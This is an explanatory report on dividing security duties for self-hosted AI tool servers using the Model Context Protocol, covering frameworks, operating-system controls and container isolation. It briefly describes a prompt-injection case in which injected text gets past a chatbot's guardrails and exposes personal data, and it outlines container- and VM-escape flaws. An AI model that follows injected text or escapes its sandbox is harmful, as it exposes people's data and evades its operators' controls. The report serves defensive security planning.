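# Security responsibility for self-hosted AI tool servers, from operating system to adapters

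## What a self-hosted AI tool server is and what it runs on

An AI tool server is a program through which a language model acts on other systems, for example by querying a database, reading a file, calling a web service or running a command. The model only produces text, and the tool server turns some of that text into operations and returns the results. A tool server is self-hosted when an organisation, called the operator, runs it on machines that it controls. The alternative is a hosted server, which a vendor runs and customers reach over the internet. The vendor patches the operating system, sets the firewall and protects the passwords. The operator of a self-hosted server must do this work itself or find out which of its suppliers does.

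Most of what researchers know about tool servers is about those that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call external tools. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024 and donated it a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP programs, are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads overstate the number of servers because automated build systems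 fetch the same library repeatedly, but the growth is clear. Anthropic reported a fourfold rise within the year in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### One request, from the question to the database and back

A company might keep its orders in a database and want its staff to be able to ask about them in plain English. It rents a Linux virtual machine from a cloud provider and runs a database tool server on it inside a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and keeps it separate from other programs. Staff use an assistant that the company's developers built with an agent framework, a library for programs in which a model chooses each step. The framework has its own format for tools, so an adapter connects it to the tool server.

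Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) names three of these parts, the host, the client and the server. The host application contains the model session and controls which tool calls go ahead; here it is the staff assistant. Each client, within the host, holds the connection to one server, so a host that uses three servers runs three clients. The server offers the tools. An adapter is code that translates between a tool server and something else, such as an agent framework, another transport or a company system. AI Engineer's *model context protocol* describes the adapter for LangChain, a popular agent framework. This adapter loads the MCP tools and passes them to an agent, whose model the developer picks separately. In the example company, the adapter also contains the MCP client.

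A question then takes the following route:

1. A member of staff types: "How many of last month's orders shipped late?"
2. The client sends the server a `tools/list` message, unless it still has a recent copy of the list. The server returns the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs that the tool accepts.
3. The adapter converts the list into the framework's format, and the host gives it to the model along with the question.
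4. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs for it. For a database tool the main input is often a query in SQL, the standard database language.
5. The host decides whether to let the call through, and may ask the user first.
6. The client sends the call to the server in a `tools/call` message.
7. The server checks the inputs, logs in to the database with an account of its own and runs the query.
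8. The rows come back through the server, the client and the adapter to the model, which writes the answer.

Without its metadata, the message in step 6 looks like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "execute_sql",
            "arguments": {"query": "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE shipped > due"}}}
```

The model writes a request as a line of text, and four other pieces of software carry it out, so the model never accesses the database directly. The database receives only the tool server's account, not the identity of the employee who made the request, unless someone builds that in.

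Step 5 is weaker than it looks. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it uses the word "should", which in a technical standard means implementers may set the advice aside. AI Engineer points out that ordinary application code can also list a server's tools and call one directly, without a model. A server may therefore receive requests that neither a model nor a person has reviewed.

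A server can also stop in the middle of a call to ask the user for input. It returns a result marked "input required", and the client collects the user's answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol release post, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gives the example of a database server confirming with the user before a query deletes data.

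The design also keeps the full conversation with the host, and no server is supposed to see into another. This separation depends on the host enforcing it. The NSA warns that a client can pass information freely to several unrelated servers, and a server's operator has no control over a host that somebody else runs.

### The two transports

A transport is the channel that carries messages between client and server. MCP has two standard transports, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies that messages have the same meaning on both. The choice of transport greatly affects security because it determines who starts the server and who can reach it.

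With the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a local process, and the two exchange messages through the process's input and output streams, one message per line. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client ends the session by closing the input stream and kills the server if it does not exit in reasonable time. Nothing listens on a network, but the server usually runs with all the rights of the user who started the host application. The client's configuration also contains a command that the machine will execute, and people disagree about who has to check it.

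With the Streamable HTTP transport, the server runs as an independent process and listens on a network address. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), it offers a single endpoint, such as a web address ending in `/mcp`, and the client sends each message there as an HTTP POST request. Many clients can use the same server, but unless the operator prevents it, so can anyone else who reaches the address. The example company uses this transport because its staff assistant and tool server run on different machines.

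Developers may also write their own transports, for example over a plain TCP connection, if they keep the message format. Stdio is the older approach. Nate Barbettini of Arcade.dev, a company that sells MCP gateways, told TechTarget that the early design drew heavily on the Language Server Protocol, a standard for code editors that matters only on a local machine. The maintainers now want a single transport. Their November 2026 roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a plan to run HTTP over the stdio streams, so that local servers keep the protection of a private channel and developers no longer have to build every feature twice.

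### The current version of the specification

MCP versions are named by date. The current version, 2026-07-28, replaced 2025-11-25. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announces a six-month schedule, with releases each March and September and the next expected on 30 March 2027.

Before the July 2026 version of the protocol, a client opened a session with a handshake, and over HTTP a server could give that session an identifier that later requests repeated. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both. Every request now carries its own protocol version and a list of what the client can do, so an operator can run several copies of a server behind an ordinary load balancer and any copy can answer any request. Over HTTP, the client must also put the method and the tool's name in the headers, where a firewall or gateway can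 read them without opening the message. The message body is still authoritative, so a filter that reads only headers depends on the server to reject requests whose headers and body don't match.

A server that has to keep state between calls, such as an open database transaction, now returns an identifier in a tool's result, and the model sends it back with the next call. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, a server with logins should check on every call that the caller has a right to use that identifier. The person who writes the tool now has to write that check.

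Servers on older versions will be around for a while. GitHub (2026) noted that all the leading SDKs stay compatible with earlier versions, and deprecated features remain for at least twelve months. A self-hosted server also stays on its installed version until its operator upgrades it. The two fullest official guides, from the NSA (May 2026) and the Coalition for Secure AI (January 2026), predate the change. Their warnings about stolen session identifiers apply to servers on the older versions, but most of their other advice does not depend on sessions.

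### The layers

MCP covers little beyond the exchange between client and server; Model Context Protocol (2025) does not specify how an application uses its model or the information it receives. The NSA quotes the MCP documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The software and settings around the protocol have to enforce those principles. They form a stack, and the table lists its layers from the bottom up, with the supplier of each in the example company.

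| Layer | What it controls | Who supplies it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and operating system | Which programs run, under which accounts, with access to which files | The cloud provider supplies the hardware and the virtual machine; the maintainers of a Linux distribution supply the operating system |
| Container | How much of the machine the server process can see and use | An open-source project supplies the container software; the company builds its container on a ready-made base from a public registry |
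| Network settings | Who can connect to the server, and where the server can connect | The cloud provider supplies a firewall; the company writes the rules |
| Server software and SDK | How the server reads messages, checks logins and hands calls to tools | The SDK's maintainers, and the outside developer of an open-source database server |
| Tool code | What each tool does with the inputs it receives | The same outside developer, plus the company's own programmers for a few extra tools |
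| Adapters and credentials | How tools reach the agent framework, and whose authority each call carries | The framework's maintainers supply the adapter; the company issues the database password and the access tokens |

Three other parts are outside the stack. An AI company supplies the model over the internet, a vendor's identity service handles staff logins, and the company hosting the server runs the database itself.

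The company wrote very little of this software, but it chose nearly all of it and controls the settings at every layer above the virtual machine. Protections in one layer can partly limit the harm from a fault in another. For example, if a fault in a tool lets a caller read any file, the harm is smaller when the tool runs in a container that holds few files. But no firewall rule helps when a legitimate user's request reaches a database account that can delete every table.

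The lower layers deserve as much attention as the AI-specific ones, judging by the threat list in a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project. The guide's contributors include staff of Anthropic, Amazon, IBM and Cisco. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) classes 7 of its 34 threats as specific to MCP, 8 as known threats that take a different form with MCP, and 19 as conventional, such as stolen credentials or command injection. The list doesn't show how often each kind of threat occurs.

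### Which deployments count as self-hosted

The same guide sorts deployments into three patterns:

- **All-local.** Client and server run on the same machine, over either transport.
- **Single-tenant.** The client connects over HTTP to a remote server that serves one customer only.
- **Multi-tenant.** A provider runs one server, and clients from many customers share it.

The patterns depend on where the server runs and how many customers share it, while self-hosting depends on who runs it, so the two do not match exactly. An all-local server is self-hosted. A single-tenant server is self-hosted if the organisation that uses it also runs it, as the example company does on its rented machine, but not if a vendor runs a dedicated copy for that organisation. Customers of a multi-tenant server are not self-hosting, and they depend on the provider to keep them separate from one another. According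 to the Coalition for Secure AI, a flaw in that separation at Asana, a maker of work-management software, affected up to 1,000 enterprises in May 2025. A company that runs one server for several client firms is self-hosting, but it owes those firms the same separation that a provider would.

The official advice on whether to self-host is mostly consistent, although it seems to conflict at first. The NSA tells organisations to deploy and maintain MCP servers locally when possible. By "locally" it appears to mean inside the organisation, since it also suggests an internal registry of approved servers. The Coalition for Secure AI considers all-local servers suitable for development and personal use, but doubts that they offer enough isolation for sensitive production data. For a service such as GitHub, it recommends the server that GitHub itself hosts over one from an unrelated third party.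 A company's own order database has no such first-party host, and a single-tenant server under the company's control fits both sets of advice.

People also use "self-hosted" loosely, for servers that a company runs itself but that receive every request through a vendor's gateway, a service that decides which requests to pass on to tool servers. Microsoft sells one, which its vice president Tina Schuchman describes in the Model Context Protocol release post as a single endpoint that centralises governance, identity and monitoring for many tools. The operator of a server behind such an endpoint runs everything from the operating system to the tool code, but access depends partly on a system that the operator can configure and cannot inspect or patch. The example company relies on an identity vendor in the same way for its staff logins. If the vendor wrongly authenticates a stranger, the tool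 server will answer the stranger's questions about orders, however well the company looks after its own machine.

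## How security duties are divided between provider, software author and operator

Cloud companies had to divide security work with their customers long before anyone ran an AI tool server. The large ones publish a shared responsibility model, a table of which party performs each security duty for a service. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud (the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs virtual machines) and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud (whatever the customer puts there).

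The provider's share depends on what the customer buys. With a finished application (software as a service, or SaaS), the provider runs nearly everything. With a managed platform (platform as a service, or PaaS), the customer supplies the program, and the provider maintains the operating system and the runtime, which is the software that executes the program. With a rented machine (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), the provider's responsibility ends at the host machine. The table below applies the split in Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* to a tool server.

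| Part | Own premises | Rented machine | Managed platform | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Company | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Company | Company | Provider | Provider |
| Tool server software | Company | Company | Company | Provider |
| Data, accounts and access rights | Company | Company | Company | Company |

The last row is the same under every arrangement. Microsoft lists four duties that the customer always keeps: data, accounts, access management and endpoints, such as staff laptops. AWS applies its usual division to the MCP server it hosts. AWS protects the infrastructure, and the customer still has to consider how sensitive its data is and which laws apply.

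The example company rents its machine, so the cloud provider's responsibility ends just below the Linux system. If somebody finds a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines, the provider fixes it for every customer, but the company has to install the updates that fix flaws in Linux. AWS calls patching a "shared control", meaning that each party patches its own part.

The cloud model has only two parties, but the company has many more suppliers. The model makes the customer responsible for the Linux distribution, the container software, the SDK, the database server and the adapter, and the table has no column for their authors. Two industry bodies published fuller schemes in 2026.

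### The CoSAI framework

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) covers AI systems in general. It divides a system into five layers and aims to name exactly one accountable party for each component. From the top down, the layers are:

1. business and usage, which includes policy, regulation and staff training;
2. information, which covers the data an AI system may use;
3. application, the software around a model, including its plugins and data connections;
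4. platform, the machines and services on which models and agents run;
5. model provider, which covers the training and supply of the model.

CoSAI also lists eight kinds of actor, but none is specifically the author or operator of a tool server, so both have to fit into broader categories. The outside developer of the company's database server comes closest to a "framework provider", a category that also suits the maintainers of the agent framework. The company falls into several categories. Its infrastructure staff count as an AI platform provider, because CoSAI includes internal teams in that category. Its programmers are application developers, and its managers hold the governance role.

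CoSAI's duty tables distinguish doing a task from being answerable for it. In the usual meaning of the terms, the "responsible" party does the work and the "accountable" party answers for the result. Four rows matter most for a tool server:

| Component | Accountable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins and data connections | Application developer | Organisation that uses the system |
| Integration security | Application developer | Organisation that uses the system |
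| Identity and access management | Organisation that uses the system | Cloud or platform provider |
| Computing infrastructure | Cloud or platform provider | No separate party |

In the identity row, the provider runs the login system, but the organisation is responsible if a former employee still has access months after leaving. In the plugins row, the developer who built a connection is responsible for it even when somebody else runs it. At the example company, both parties are in-house, so this row mainly divides responsibility between departments. The programmers who connected the staff assistant to the order database remain accountable for that connection after the operations team takes over the server.

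The framework has four operating models: a finished AI application, a managed AI platform, a managed platform for agents, and rented infrastructure. CoSAI expects most organisations to mix them, as the example company does by running its tool server on rented infrastructure and using a language model supplied as a managed service. For rented infrastructure, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for the operating system, the frameworks, the monitoring and the guardrails (rules and filters that limit what an AI system does). The provider is responsible for computing, storage and networking. The framework has no column for an organisation with its own hardware, which would have to take on the provider's three responsibilities as well.

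For operators, these detailed tables are a more reliable guide than CoSAI's summary chart. For rented infrastructure, the chart marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". CoSAI defines the first term to mean that the provider offers no default controls and the second to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer, so a layer cannot be both.

The framework is most useful for sorting out a failure that crosses several layers. CoSAI's example is a prompt injection, in which text reaches a model as data and the model follows it as an instruction. The injected text gets past a customer-service chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties then answer for different things:

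- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud or platform provider answers for the isolation that limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and having a plan for incidents.

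If the same thing happened to the example company's order database, the company would hold the third and fourth positions and much of the second, because it set up the container itself. Companies that sell AI technology, including Cisco, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, contributed to the framework, according to CoSAI (2026). The framework still gives the model provider a share of the responsibility, but an organisation that hosts its own tools takes on most of it.

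The scheme is weakest where a supplier has no contract with the operator. CoSAI wants evidence for every assignment. It asks agent framework providers for a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over several months. A volunteer who publishes a database server is unlikely to have one. CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to law, contracts and company policy, and advises organisations to settle remedies in their contracts with each supplier. The example company can do that with its cloud provider, but it has only a licence from the developer of its database server.

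### The Cloud Security Alliance's model and its controls

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud services, divides duties by control objective. Each objective in its AI Controls Matrix describes something an organisation must achieve, such as checking its own systems for vulnerabilities at least once a month. In *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, Bregkou (2026) counts 247 objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 objectives in the first version. The Alliance distributes them across five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) describes an orchestrated service provider as a supplier of the platforms and orchestration layers that connect models to a company's systems.

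A company that hosts its own tool server but buys its model from somebody else would leave most of the security work undone if it followed only the guidelines for AI customers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) consists largely of instructions for checking other people's evidence, such as reading the provider's audit report, following up on the auditor's findings and keeping proof that fixes arrived within the contract's deadlines. For a self-hosted server, the company has to produce much of that evidence itself. It therefore also needs the guidelines for orchestrated service providers and application providers, at least for the parts that it builds and runs.

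The matrix includes ordinary infrastructure security, which many AI-specific schemes leave out. Bregkou compares it with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and finds that AIUC-1 has no equivalent for 104 of the matrix's 247 objectives. Of those, 97 are general controls, such as physical security and business continuity, which AIUC-1 leaves to older standards by design. A certificate for an agent product therefore provides little evidence about the security of the machine an operator will run it on.

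The Cloud Security Alliance designed the matrix for AI services in general. Agents raise further questions because they act on their own, keep memory between tasks, pass work to other agents and use tools that belong to other organisations. The Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) therefore sets out who owns the controls at each of ten layers of an agent system. Its companion paper, *AI Agents* (2026), sorts these layers into three groups: infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3); agency, environment and execution (layers 4 to 7); and governance and accountability (layers 8 to 10).

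Agent 3SRM also introduces an Agent Owner, the entity ultimately accountable for everything the agent does. The owner can delegate work but not this accountability. The model also defines chains of accountability for when an agent delegates a task to a sub-agent.

### Where the two schemes differ

CoSAI and the Alliance both add layers to the cloud model, along with separate roles for AI model developers and application builders. CoSAI names the parties responsible for broad components and refers readers elsewhere for the controls, while the Alliance assigns hundreds of specific objectives. An organisation could use CoSAI's tables to decide which department is responsible for a component and the Alliance's matrix to determine what that department must do.

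CoSAI and the Alliance disagree about who is accountable for an agent's actions. CoSAI assigns accountability by the agent's level of independence, from L0 to L5. When a person starts each action, the user or the organisation is accountable. When the agent works with approvals or within guardrails, the application developer is. At the two highest levels, the developer and the agent platform's provider share accountability, which is hard to reconcile with CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per activity. The Alliance gives the Agent Owner ultimate accountability in every case.

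The difference matters little to the example company, which built its own assistant. If the assistant misread a question and deleted a table, CoSAI would assign responsibility to the programmers whose guardrails let the query through, and the Alliance would assign it to the Agent Owner. Both are presumably inside the company. With a vendor's assistant, CoSAI's approach could place much of the accountability on the vendor's developers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) is closer to the Alliance's position and holds that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI sells agents and benefits from that rule, but it is also the safer one for an operator to plan around, because the operator loses the data even if the vendor is accountable.

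OpenAI also addresses a case that neither scheme treats directly, in which an agent on a vendor's platform calls a tool server that the customer runs on its own machines. In OpenAI's account, the customer remains responsible for connectors it manages, such as this server, even when a remote agent starts the request. The example company would therefore keep every duty for its database server if it replaced its home-made assistant with a hosted one.

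### What a vendor keeps when the customer runs its product

Vendors of customer-hosted software publish more specific lists. Runlayer sells a gateway, either hosted or self-hosted, that scans agents' traffic for prompt injection and data theft, and its *Shared Responsibility Model* compares the two versions. A customer who self-hosts takes over provisioning machines, installing updates, monitoring, backing up databases, managing capacity, and securing the network and hosts. Runlayer still writes the detection rules, publishes new releases and supports the application. The customer and Runlayer share incident response. The customer investigates the infrastructure first, and Runlayer helps if its application is at fault. In both versions, the customer configures the product and connects it to their company's login system.

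PTC's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides duties similarly for Codebeamer AI, an engineering product that customers run in Microsoft's cloud. PTC builds and scans the container images (the packaged files from which containers start) and releases patched images when it finds a flaw in the product. The customer installs the patched images, checks that everything still works, keeps the logs and has staff on call.

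In both lists, the vendor's part of patching ends when it releases a new version. The customer's machine stays vulnerable until the customer installs that version, and an attacker can read the release notes in the meantime. Support is negotiable. Runlayer sets its response times in each customer's order form and sells monitoring and patching for self-hosted installations as an extra.

A self-hosted product may also stay connected to its vendor. Runlayer runs a shared service that handles logins to outside applications, and self-hosted customers can use it or set up each login themselves. Customers who use it run the rest of the product but depend on a component they don't control for access to those applications.

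Neither list is a model for the example company's open-source database server, because its developer has made no such commitments. Such a developer may fix flaws quickly for years and then stop. The NSA points out that many popular MCP servers, including some that work with databases and file systems, no longer have active maintainers. It advises organisations to choose supported projects. When a maintainer stops, the operator must repair the code or replace the server.

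### How much the protocol guarantees

The MCP standard does little to force servers to behave safely, so it compensates only slightly for weak suppliers. The MCP project publishes a statement of what MCP does not defend against. The NSA concludes that MCP's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". In the version of the specification that it examined, logins were optional, the rules for expiring and revoking access tokens were only recommendations, and developers decided what to log. A server could therefore conform to MCP without checking any of its callers. The July 2026 version did not reverse this, and it also leaves its new check on state identifiers to tool authors.

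"Implementation" covers the work of both the software author and the operator, and the NSA's advice applies to both. An author has to write a check on a tool's inputs, and an operator has to choose a server that contains one. An operator can carry out most of the agency's recommendations without changing the server's code, using common tools such as firewalls, sandboxes and reverse proxies (which receive requests on a server's behalf). The NSA also recommends tasks that an author cannot do for the operator, such as keeping an inventory of every deployed server with its version and patch history, and regularly scanning the company's own network for servers that nobody approved.

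### Self-hosting compared with a hosted service

The NSA prefers local servers most strongly for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. With a hosted server, another company also handles the data and could leak it through its staff, logs or security flaws.

The Asana incident of May 2025 supports this advice. Asana's own system had a flaw in the separation between customers, so no customer could install a fix. Customers could only disconnect, and only after they learned of the flaw.

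A company that runs a server only for itself has no customers to keep apart, but it can still make the same mistake with its own employees. In the example company, a clerk and a finance director both reach the database through the tool server's account, so they get the same access unless somebody adds a check on the individual employee.

Self-hosting a tool server removes one outside party that handles the data, but the model provider remains. The example company's order data still goes to the AI company that runs its model. OpenAI notes that prompts, retrieved documents and tool results may go to the model provider even when an organisation manages the agent on its own machines.

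The main argument for a hosted service is that it saves labour. Microsoft argues that organisations with their own data centres probably leave some security duties undone for lack of resources, and that attackers exploit the gaps. Microsoft sells hosted services and gives no figures to support this argument. The NSA gives none for its own preference either, so neither position rests on a comparison of how often hosted and self-hosted servers fail. Microsoft's point about resources is still plausible, because much of the work recurs. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix calls for new threat signatures every week, a search for vulnerabilities every month, and an independent audit and a review of suppliers every year. For agents that work under human approval or supervision, CoSAI adds a test every three months of the mechanism that lets a person stop them. A small company may have only one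 person to do all of this, and no one to cover when that person is away.

Several arrangements lie between the two. The example company could move its database server to a managed container service, where AWS configures the operating system and network and the customer remains responsible for its own software. Runlayer's hosted version gives each customer separate infrastructure, which avoids the kind of sharing that failed at Asana, although the vendor can still make other mistakes. A company can also keep its server and pay someone to patch it.

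For the order database, a managed container service looks like the best choice unless the company already has people who maintain Linux machines. It keeps the tool server under the company's control and removes the most routine patching. The company would still have to update the database server and its SDK, protect the password and decide which tables the server's account can read or change.

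## The operating system and the container

An intruder may take over a tool server through a fault in a tool, a poisoned update or a missing login check. Operating system controls prevent none of these, but they limit what the intruder can read, change and start afterwards, which largely determines how far the damage spreads.

### What a process inherits from its account

On Linux, every process (a running program) belongs to a user account. When a process opens a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the account's rights, regardless of how the program will use the file. A new process normally inherits the account of the process that started it, so a tool server started over stdio usually has all of its user's rights. Setuid programs are an exception. They run with the rights of the program file's owner, often the administrator, no matter who starts them.

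An intruder who controls the server process can do the following:

- **Read** every file open to the account. On a developer's laptop, these include source code, saved cloud logins and the keys for other machines.
- **Change** every file that the account can write, including start-up scripts, so that the intruder's code runs again at the next login.
- **Start** any program that the account may run, such as a command shell, and open connections to other machines.

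If the account is root, the Linux administrator account, these powers cover almost the whole machine.

The NSA advises operators to explicitly block a server's access to sensitive files and internal networks that it does not need. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for a sandbox (a restricted environment) around every server that reads files, runs commands, opens network connections or executes code written by a model. The order database server opens network connections, so the coalition's advice applies to it.

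### The controls and their limits

The simplest control is to run the tool server under an account used for nothing else. This keeps an intruder out of other users' private files and stops changes to system programs. The intruder can still read the server's own secrets, such as the database password, and any file that is open to all accounts. By default, root inside a Docker container is the same user as root on the host. An operator can avoid this by running the server under an unprivileged account inside the container. User namespaces also help, because they map the container's root to an ordinary account on the host.

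A read-only file system stops an intruder from replacing the server's code or leaving a program on disk, though most servers then need a small writable directory for temporary files. It does not stop an intruder from reading files, and a kernel flaw can bypass it, as Copy Fail did in April 2026. Linux keeps recently read files in a part of memory called the page cache. According to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), any local user could change four bytes at a time in the cached copy of a file that the user had permission only to read. The kernel never wrote the change to disk, so integrity checks on the stored file did not detect it. An attacker could become root by altering a setuid program this way.

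Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities, such as the right to reconfigure the network. A process can give up those it does not need, and a typical tool server needs none. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes CVE-2026-72018 (a CVE number is a public identifier for one known vulnerability), which an attacker can exploit only with the network administration capability. A container without that capability is therefore safe from this flaw. Copy Fail, however, required no capabilities beyond those a default container has.

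Programs use system calls to get files, memory and connections from the kernel. Seccomp, a filter inside the kernel, rejects chosen calls before the kernel acts on them. Docker, a widely used container program, blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls by default. Each blocked call removes some kernel code that an intruder could otherwise attack, but the filter must allow the calls that ordinary programs need. It also cannot read data stored at a memory address that the call passes.

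Docker (2026) ran into both limits when it tried to block Copy Fail. The attack needs a particular type of socket (an endpoint for communication), and seccomp could block the usual call that creates one. But an older call, `socketcall`, passes the type through memory that seccomp cannot inspect. Docker therefore blocked all use of the older call in Engine 29.4.2, which cut off the network for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 replaced that block with AppArmor and SELinux rules.

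AppArmor and SELinux enforce mandatory access rules, which the administrator sets and the confined process cannot change. The kernel checks these rules when it creates a socket or opens a file, whichever system call the program used. The rules can also confine a server to its own directories. But their protection depends on the host's settings. Docker's SELinux rule works only if the operator turns on SELinux support in Docker, and a machine with neither system remained vulnerable to Copy Fail through the older call until it had a new kernel.

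Resource limits cap the memory, processor time and number of processes a server can use. They keep a runaway query or a malicious loop from bringing down the machine, but they don't protect data or cover everything that containers share. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured the remaining interference by running a test program while starting seven memory-intensive programs beside it, one every ten minutes. The test program slowed down in an ordinary container because the containers were competing for the same locks in the kernel. It kept its speed in Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for very small virtual machines (microVMs), which had already obtained its memory from the host.

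The NSA recommends using seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux to isolate each tool's execution. Many servers run all their tools in one process, so the tools share the same rights. At the example company, the extra tools its programmers wrote can read the database password even if they never use the database. Separating them from the other tools would mean running two servers.

### Why a container is a weak boundary

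A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host. The kernel gives these processes their own view of the files, the network and other processes, and applies the controls above to them. All containers on a machine use the same kernel, so one flaw in it can defeat several controls at once. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore tells operators not to rely on containers as a strong security boundary. Amazon takes the same view in the AWS security bulletin *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) and adds that it doesn't use containers to separate its customers from one another.

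CVE-2026-80521, a flaw from August 2026, shows how an escape can get past the controls. The flaw is in the code that cleans up Unix sockets, which processes on the same machine use to communicate. According to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026), this code can free memory while a list still points to it. The next clean-up follows the pointer into memory that may hold something else. The default seccomp filters of Docker and Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines) permit these sockets because so many programs need them. An intruder in a container could therefore use permitted calls to become root on the host. The security firm DepthFirst published working exploit code in September, although nobody had confirmed an attack.

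Copy Fail also crossed container boundaries because the host and its containers share one page cache. Containers built from the same base can share files in that cache, so a change in one container could affect the others.

The flaws of November 2025 were in runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers, and exploiting them required a different method. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) describes three of them. To hide sensitive kernel control files from a container, runc covers them with `/dev/null`, an empty device. An attacker who replaced `/dev/null` with a link at the right moment could cause runc to make one of those control files writable. One such file specifies the program that the kernel runs with full rights on the host after a crash. A second flaw worked the same way through the container's console. The third, CVE-2025-52881,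 let an attacker redirect runc's own writes and could disable the AppArmor or SELinux rules for the container.

All three flaws required the attacker to influence how a container started, for example through a malicious image or build file. Operators that ran only trusted images were not exposed, but many tool servers come as ready-made images from strangers, so this requirement offers little protection. User namespaces or an unprivileged account inside the container would have blocked the first two flaws. Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself runs without administrator rights, against the third.

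Escapes of this kind are getting easier to find. DepthFirst's AI model found the socket flaw, and researchers at Theori found Copy Fail with an AI tool. Cybernews quotes DepthFirst's count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by the time of its September report. The number overstates the danger, since the kernel's maintainers assign an identifier to almost any bug fix that might affect security, and few of those bugs allow an escape. DepthFirst also sells security products. Amazon's refusal to separate customers by containers is stronger evidence of the danger, because the company pays for the alternative.

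The harm from an escape also depends on what else runs on the host. If the example company's rented machine runs only the order database server, an intruder who escapes the container gains little beyond logs and system settings, but if the machine also runs the payroll system, the container is the only thing keeping the intruder out of it.

### gVisor, Kata Containers and virtual machines

Operators can add more isolation between a tool server and the host's kernel. Google's gVisor handles most of a container's system calls itself, so the container rarely reaches the host's kernel. Kata Containers runs each container in a light virtual machine with its own kernel, and Firecracker does much the same with microVMs. An attacker who compromises the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to escape the virtual machine. CERT/CC notes that Copy Fail alone could not provide that escape.

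*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured how long each takes to start a container. The paper presents a competing product, Edera, but its figures for the other systems give a fair idea of their startup times.

| System | Kernel that serves the container | Start-up time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker with runc | The host's | 0.57 s | One kernel flaw can expose the host |
| gVisor | gVisor's own code, with some help from the host's kernel | 0.68 s | Some programs don't run |
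| Kata Containers | One per container | 1.9 s | Uses more memory and needs hardware support |
| Firecracker | One per microVM | 2.4 s | Needs hardware support |

An extra second or two of startup time is trivial for a server that runs for weeks, but it matters when an operator starts a fresh sandbox for every tool call, as some might for code that a model has written. Any slowdown after startup depends on the work. *Goldilocks Isolation* found that copying memory was noticeably slower in gVisor and Firecracker than in the other systems. A database tool server spends most of its time waiting for the database, so the company probably wouldn't notice either delay.

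*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of full virtualisation because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. However, gVisor is more practical on many rented machines. Kata and Firecracker need the processor's virtualisation features, and a rented machine is already a virtual machine, so they work there only if the provider allows one virtual machine to run inside another. gVisor can work without this. The company could also rent a second small machine and run only the tool server on it, which gives the server its own kernel without any new software.

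Virtual machines have flaws too. Arnold's *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (2026) describes one in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, that let a guest machine crash its host. The flaw affected only hosts that allow virtual machines to run inside other virtual machines, a feature Kata needs on a rented machine. Three months later, researchers disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the code that handles a guest's network packets on the host. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that an attack read host memory from inside the live sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud hosting company. A later version of the attack took full control of the host, but only in a laboratory.

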